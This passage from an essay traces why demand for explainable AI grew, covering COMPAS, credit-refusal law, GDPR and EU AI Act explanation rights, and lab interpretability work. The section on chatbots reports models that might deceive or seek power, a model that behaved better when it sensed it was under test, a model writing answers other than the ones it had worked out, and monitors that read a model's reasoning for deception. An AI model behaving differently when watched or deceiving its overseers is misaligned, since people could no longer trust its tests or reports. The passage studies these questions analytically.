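where $p$ is the share of the group who are arrested again, and PPV is the share of those rated risky who are. In Broward County $p$ was 51% for Black defendants and 39% for white defendants. When $p$ differs, a score with the same PPV and the same miss rate for both groups must produce different false alarm rates. A full explanation of how COMPAS worked would not have settled this argument, which was about which of these rates ought to be equal. ProPublica had also found the disparity without any access to the model, by comparing scores with outcomes, just as Krishnan would recommend.

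A second dispute was about secrecy. In July 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court decided the appeal of Eric Loomis, whom a judge had sentenced to six years in prison after referring to his COMPAS score. Loomis argued that he could not challenge the score because the company treated its calculation as a trade secret. The court let judges keep using COMPAS but required a written warning that, among other things, the company did not disclose how it weighted the factors.

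The formula Northpointe kept secret may have been simple. The company's guide for practitioners describes the score for violent reoffending as a weighted sum of a few quantities, including age, age at first arrest and history of violence, but leaves out the weights. If the company had published them, a lawyer could have redone the calculation by hand, so Loomis needed disclosure more than a new explanation method. XAI researchers nevertheless went on to cite COMPAS as a typical black box, though it was one only in the first of the two senses, in which outsiders have no access.

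### Credit refusals since the 1970s

Some legal duties to explain decisions predate the expert systems that followed MYCIN. Since 1976, the US Equal Credit Opportunity Act has entitled people to the reasons when a lender turns them down. Regulation B, which implements the Act, requires lenders to give the specific principal reasons, so they may not simply write that the applicant failed to reach the required score.

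The official commentary on the regulation describes one acceptable way for a lender to choose the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points on each factor with the average points of applicants who only just passed, and reports the factors with the largest shortfall. This is a simple feature attribution with a chosen baseline, and it predates SHAP by decades. The commentary adds that more than four reasons are unlikely to help, and that the lender need not describe how or why a factor counted against the applicant.

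The invented bank's list would therefore meet most of what American law requires, once the bank put it into words such as "existing debt too high". The notice does not have to say what would get the applicant the loan, so the letter's misleading hint about debt would not count against the bank. The bank also does not have to examine the inside of its model.

In 2022 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, the responsible US agency, confirmed in a circular that lenders must give specific reasons even when they use a complex algorithm. Such guidance is easy to reverse, and the bureau withdrew dozens of its guidance documents in May 2025. But the duty does not depend on the guidance, because Congress wrote it into the statute.

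For most of this period the duty led to little research, because lenders used scorecards and logistic regression, which made the reasons for a decision easy to find. This became harder when lenders wanted to use models that did not calculate each factor's contribution separately.

### Does the GDPR contain a right to explanation?

Europe has also had rules on automated decisions since at least 1978, when a French law gave people the right to know and contest the reasoning used in automated processing whose results were held against them. The EU's Data Protection Directive of 1995 gave people a right to know the logic involved in certain automated decisions. Its successor, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), was adopted in April 2016 and took effect in May 2018.

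Bryce Goodman and Seth Flaxman argued in 2016 that the GDPR would create a "right to explanation". They thought an adequate explanation must at least describe how the input features relate to the prediction, so that people could tell, for instance, which features mattered most. Their paper gave machine-learning researchers a legal reason for work that many already wanted to do.

Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Luciano Floridi replied within a year that no such right existed. Their case rested on the structure of the text:

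- Article 22(3), which is binding, lists safeguards for people subject to automated decisions. They can obtain human intervention, express their view and contest the decision, but the list does not mention an explanation.
- Recital 71 does mention one. But a recital is part of the introduction to an EU law and cannot create a right by itself.
- Articles 13 to 15 require "meaningful information about the logic involved". Wachter and colleagues read this as a general description of the system, which a company could write before it had made any decision about the person.

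They also pointed out that the European Parliament had proposed putting a right to explanation in the binding text, but the final version left it out. Other lawyers answered that information is hardly meaningful if it does not help a person contest the decision. Although lawyers disagreed, much technical work treated the matter as settled. As late as 2024, Calderon and Reichart cited Goodman and Flaxman when describing the GDPR's right to explanation as an explicit regulatory requirement.

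The question reached the EU's highest court in a dispute over a mobile phone contract. An Austrian operator had refused a customer, CK, a €10-a-month contract because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found her not creditworthy. But the score the agency sent CK showed very good credit, and the agency told her that it had given certain socio-demographic data equal weight. A court-appointed expert thought CK should receive the mathematical formula, her value for each factor and the ranges within which different data got the same value. The expert also wanted the agency to list other scores from the six months before and after hers so that she could check this information.

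In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025, case C-203/22), the Court of Justice of the EU found "a genuine right to an explanation" in Article 15 of the GDPR, covering both how the decision-making mechanism worked and its result. The court used recital 71, which is not itself binding, to interpret the article. It held that people need to understand the reasons for a decision before they can use their right to contest it. The ruling is closer to Goodman and Flaxman's view that the right exists than to their critics' position.

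The judges did not adopt the expert's list. They held that the company has to describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" so that the person can understand which of their data it used and how. A complex formula alone would not be enough, and neither would a detailed description of every step, because neither is concise and intelligible. The company can't avoid this obligation by arguing that the calculation is too complex.

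The words "actually applied" amount to a legal requirement that explanations be faithful, which a clear and plausible account of a different calculation would not meet. Dun & Bradstreet had given CK an account that did not match the refusal she had received, and the judges held that the agency must explain the difference between the score it had sent her and the result of the actual profiling.

For credit profiles, the judges suggested that it could be enough to tell people how far a change in their data would have led to a different result. This is close to the counterfactual explanation, which Wachter, Mittelstadt and Chris Russell had proposed in 2017 as something companies could provide "without opening the black box". An agency can produce one by rerunning its model on altered data, without access to activations or parameters. Whether a single counterfactual describes a procedure is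 debatable, since two very different models can change their result at the same point. The judges left the decision to the Austrian court.

This case also involved trade secrets. Austrian law generally denied people access to information that would reveal one, but the judges ruled that EU law does not allow such a blanket exception. A company that claims a secret must show the material to the data-protection authority or a court, which decides how much the person may see. There was no such review in Loomis's case, and the company kept the weights to itself.

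The right applies only to decisions based solely on automated processing. But the same Court had held in 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, that a score can itself be such a decision if a lender relies on it heavily. A bank whose staff actually weigh the score against other evidence may still fall outside the rule.

### The AI Act and its postponed duties

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, divides the task of explaining between the company that provides a high-risk AI system and the organisation that deploys it. High-risk uses include deciding who gets a loan or a job. Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it properly, and to supply instructions that cover its accuracy and limitations. Article 86 requires the deployer to give the person affected "clear and meaningful explanations" of the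 AI system's role in the procedure and of the main elements of the decision, according to the text reproduced in *Article 86 Right to Explanation of Individual Decision-Making* by the law firm Mishcon de Reya.

Article 86 covers more decisions than the GDPR in that it also applies when a person makes the decision on the basis of a system's output. But the explanation it requires may be shallower. A letter could satisfy the requirement to explain "the main elements of the decision" by giving the grounds for refusing a loan and stating that a loan officer consulted a score, with little about how the model arrived at that score.

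The right to explanation in the EU's AI Act did not originate in broad public demand. BEUC, the European association of consumer organisations, says in *Consumers right to explanation under AI decision making* (2026) that it successfully called for the right. BEUC has an interest in presenting itself as influential, but its account is consistent with an opinion piece from the Dutch research programme AlgoSoc, which says the right entered the Act quietly while politicians argued over prohibited uses and generative AI.

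In July 2026 the EU changed the timetable through the Digital Omnibus on AI, the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026). According to the text published in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), the sections that classify high-risk systems and set their requirements, including Article 13, now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses such as credit and recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products. The legislators blamed delays to the technical standards that companies were supposed to follow.

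The Omnibus did not amend Article 86, which the European Commission's *Article 86* page places in a separate chapter on market surveillance. According to the law-firm guide *EU Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), provisions that were neither already in force nor postponed have applied since 2 August 2026, which should include Article 86. It probably has very little practical effect yet, because it covers only high-risk systems and the rules for classifying them are among those postponed. The amended Article 111 also exempts most high-risk systems that reach the market before the new date, unless their design changes significantly afterwards. On a literal reading, a private bank that introduces a credit model in 2026 may owe applicants no explanation under Article 86 until it significantly redesigns the model.

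A bank that buys its model can't explain any part of the model that the supplier doesn't disclose, and the supplier's duty to help under Article 13 of the EU AI Act has not yet taken effect. *EU AI Act Article 86*, an unofficial guide for deployers, advises them to use the purchase contract to secure the information they need.

| Rule | What someone has to explain | Does it require looking inside the model? | Status in December 2026 |
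|---|---|---|---|
| US Equal Credit Opportunity Act | The specific principal reasons for refusing credit | No | In force |
| GDPR, Article 15 | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | Not usually, since showing how changed data would alter the result may be enough | In force |
| AI Act, Article 13 | To the deployer, how to interpret and use the output | Not expressly | Postponed to December 2027 or August 2028 |
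| AI Act, Article 86 | The AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | No | Formally applicable, with little practical effect yet |

Regulators can ask for more than applicants can. Under the Omnibus, the EU's AI Office may order the companies it supervises to provide "access to, and explanations relating to, their AI systems". A company might answer with results from probes or circuits, but it could just as well supply documents and test results. These laws therefore support the branch of XAI that explains single decisions from inputs and outputs, but give hardly any direct reason to study attention heads.

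### Chatbots and the laboratories' own demand

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022, and the public soon used language models widely. Calderon and Reichart report that the number of papers on interpreting NLP models doubled with the arrival of large language models. ACL had created its interpretability track two years before ChatGPT's release, so mass use cannot explain how the research began. It more plausibly accelerated the work and changed it, for example by drawing users towards explanations that models write themselves.

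The demand to explain the inner workings of language models came mostly from the people building and studying them. Barez and colleagues note that early research on what networks can represent, such as Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert's work of 1969, had nothing to do with AI safety, whereas many researchers doing mechanistic studies now cite safety as their motive. This demand is unusual because the developers already have every parameter and activation, and no applicant or court is asking them for reasons.

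The fullest statement of this motive by the head of an AI company is *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), by Dario Amodei of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. He argues that an AI model could learn to deceive people or seek power without anyone intending it, because nobody designs what these models learn. Testing its behaviour would then be unreliable, because a deceptive model would behave well in tests. He compares such testing to asking someone whether they are a terrorist. If he is right, developers need evidence from the model's internals, which SHAP scores and counterfactuals would not provide.

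Amodei wanted something like an MRI scan to reveal a wide range of faults in a model before release. Anthropic aimed for interpretability to "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027, though he estimated that the full MRI would take five to ten years to develop. He worried that this would be too late, since he thought extremely capable AI could arrive in 2026 or 2027.

The evidence he offered was promising but thin. Anthropic had found over 30 million features in one medium-sized model, but he estimated that the model might contain a billion or more concepts. In an exercise, one team planted a fault in a model and several other teams looked for it. Several found it, and some of those found interpretability tools useful, but this does not show that they needed the tools. Anthropic had found the 30 million features with sparse autoencoders, a method that had disappointed Google DeepMind's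 researchers a month before the essay.

Amodei also states a commercial motive in the essay. Anthropic hoped to gain an advantage in industries that especially value explanations of decisions, and he invited competitors to invest in interpretability if they did not want that to happen. He says opacity is "literally a legal blocker" for uses such as mortgage assessment, where the law requires explanations. This overstates US law, which requires lenders to give the principal reasons for a decision but lets them choose how to identify those reasons. A lender may still avoid using a language model because it can't be sure of reporting the true reasons.

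Amodei opposed any legal requirement to scan models this way, at least for now, because the methods were so immature that lawmakers would not know what to require. He preferred requiring companies to publish their safety practices, including any use of interpretability. His argument serves the interests of his company, which would be subject to a scanning requirement, but the state of the methods in 2025 supports it.

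Companies publish some interpretability findings in system cards, the documents that accompany a new model. In the September 2025 card for Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic reported that it had suppressed internal representations linked to the model's recognising that it was being tested. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, which suggests that ordinary tests had made it look better than it was. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 reports that, during training, the model sometimes worked out one answer to a problem but kept writing a different one, with signs of distress in the text. Anthropic's researchers examined the activations and found active features that they had labelled as panic and anxiety.

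The first result is more useful, because the researchers changed something inside the model and measured how its behaviour changed. In the second, a feature that responds to anxious text would presumably be active whenever the model writes such text, so the finding adds little to what the transcript already shows. In both cards, the internal analysis supplements a much larger set of behavioural tests. Other companies have relied on different evidence. OpenAI's card for GPT-5, published in August 2025, described a monitor that read the model's written reasoning for signs of deception. The companies choose which of these investigations to publish, and outsiders can't repeat them without the models' parameters.

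### Does explainable AI shield the rest of AI?

Berkouk, Arfaoui and Pialat (2025) propose a less flattering source of demand in *Why take an interest in the sociology of xAI science?*, an analysis from the research lab of France's data-protection authority. They collected more than 16,000 XAI publications from Semantic Scholar and looked at who wrote the most-cited ones. Nearly 60% of the 100 most-cited XAI authors had published nothing on deep learning before they took up XAI. Only ten of the 100 most-cited authors in AI appeared in the collection, and only one had co-written any of its 100 most-cited papers.

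Berkouk and colleagues take this as support for their view of XAI as a border zone with conflicting demands. In their view, researchers at the core of AI improve performance, while XAI researchers answer to soldiers, regulators, customers and critics. They also found that literature reviews make up at least five times as large a share of publications in XAI as in comparable areas of computer science. They read these reviews as repeated, unsuccessful attempts to impose order on the field. They suggest that XAI has the effect of absorbing criticism and making AI easier to accept, but stress that XAI researchers do not intend this.

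In practice, explanations are sometimes used to win people's trust, and they succeed when people stop objecting. A data scientist interviewed by Dhaini and colleagues needed explanations to win over hesitant clients. Calderon and Reichart mention Facebook's "Why am I seeing this ad" tool, which the company built to increase trust.

But the figures on authors also fit other accounts. Doctors and human-computer interaction researchers may have entered XAI to solve problems of their own, and a new field that draws on many disciplines would need a lot of reviews. Showing that XAI works as a shield would require evidence that deployments went ahead, or criticism faded, because someone supplied an explanation. Berkouk and colleagues don't provide this evidence, and they present the idea as an unconfirmed hypothesis.

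Explainability has also served purposes other than reassuring critics. In the pneumonia study, the researchers decided against deploying a model because they wanted one they could read. LIME exposed problems in a newsgroup classifier that had excellent accuracy. The organisations that Bhatt and colleagues interviewed mostly gave explanations to their own engineers, who used them to look for bugs.

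Berkouk and colleagues' hypothesis fits NLP interpretability even less well. Linzen and colleagues were curious about grammar, and Elman's experiments date from around 1990, when there was hardly any public criticism of neural networks to absorb. Mechanistic interpretability is not marginal to AI either. It developed inside OpenAI and Anthropic, and Yoshua Bengio, one of the most-cited researchers in deep learning, is a senior adviser on Barez and colleagues' survey. The hypothesis may well describe the part of XAI that serves customers and regulators, but it does not explain the whole field.

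### What came before the growth

Published counts place the start of rapid growth in XAI between 2016 and 2018. The earliest date comes from Berkouk and colleagues, who found a sudden rise in the use of "explainability" and related words from 2016.

| Pressure | When it began | Compared with the growth of XAI |
|---|---|---|
| Reasons for refusing credit (US) | 1976 | Four decades earlier |
| Rights to the logic of automated decisions | 1978 in France, 1995 in the EU | Two to four decades earlier |
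| Hidden faults in medical models | Mid-1990s | Two decades earlier |
| Success of deep learning in vision | 2012 | Four to six years earlier |
| DARPA's programme | Planned in 2015, research from 2017 | Just before |
| COMPAS dispute | 2016 | Just before |
| GDPR | Adopted in 2016, in effect from 2018 | Just before, and during |
| Mass use of chatbots | Late 2022 | Later |
| EU AI Act | 2024 | Later |

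It is easier to rule out a cause by its date than to establish one. Chatbots and the AI Act came too late to have started the growth, though either may have sustained it. Older legal duties and the pneumonia researchers' worries existed for decades without producing a large field, so neither was enough by itself. They may have become pressing only with deep learning, since a duty to give reasons, for example, is much harder to meet with a neural network than with a scorecard.

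That leaves four candidates between 2012 and 2018, too close together to separate by date. They are also not independent. DARPA planned its programme because deep learning worked well but nobody could follow its reasoning, and the same success drew money and students into every branch of AI. If deep learning caused both the new policies and the new papers, the papers would have followed the policies even if no researcher had read the GDPR. Publication delays make the order harder to establish, since a 2017 paper may report work that began in 2015.

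Berkouk and colleagues found highly cited papers that gave the GDPR as a major reason for their work as early as 2017, before it took effect. These statements don't settle whether the law prompted the research, because researchers use introductions to persuade reviewers and funders that a topic matters, and a new law is a convenient argument for a project already under way. Few of the surveyed practitioners had wanted explanations for compliance. The shift from "interpretability" to "explainability", the word DARPA promoted, also complicates the question.

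Comparing research areas would be more informative than a single timeline. If the law was the main cause of the demand for explanations, research on explaining credit and hiring decisions should have grown much faster than research on explanations that no law requires. Research on fast approximations of airflow simulations offers a small test. No law requires engineers to explain these models, yet papers on interpretable and explainable versions also began to multiply around 2018.
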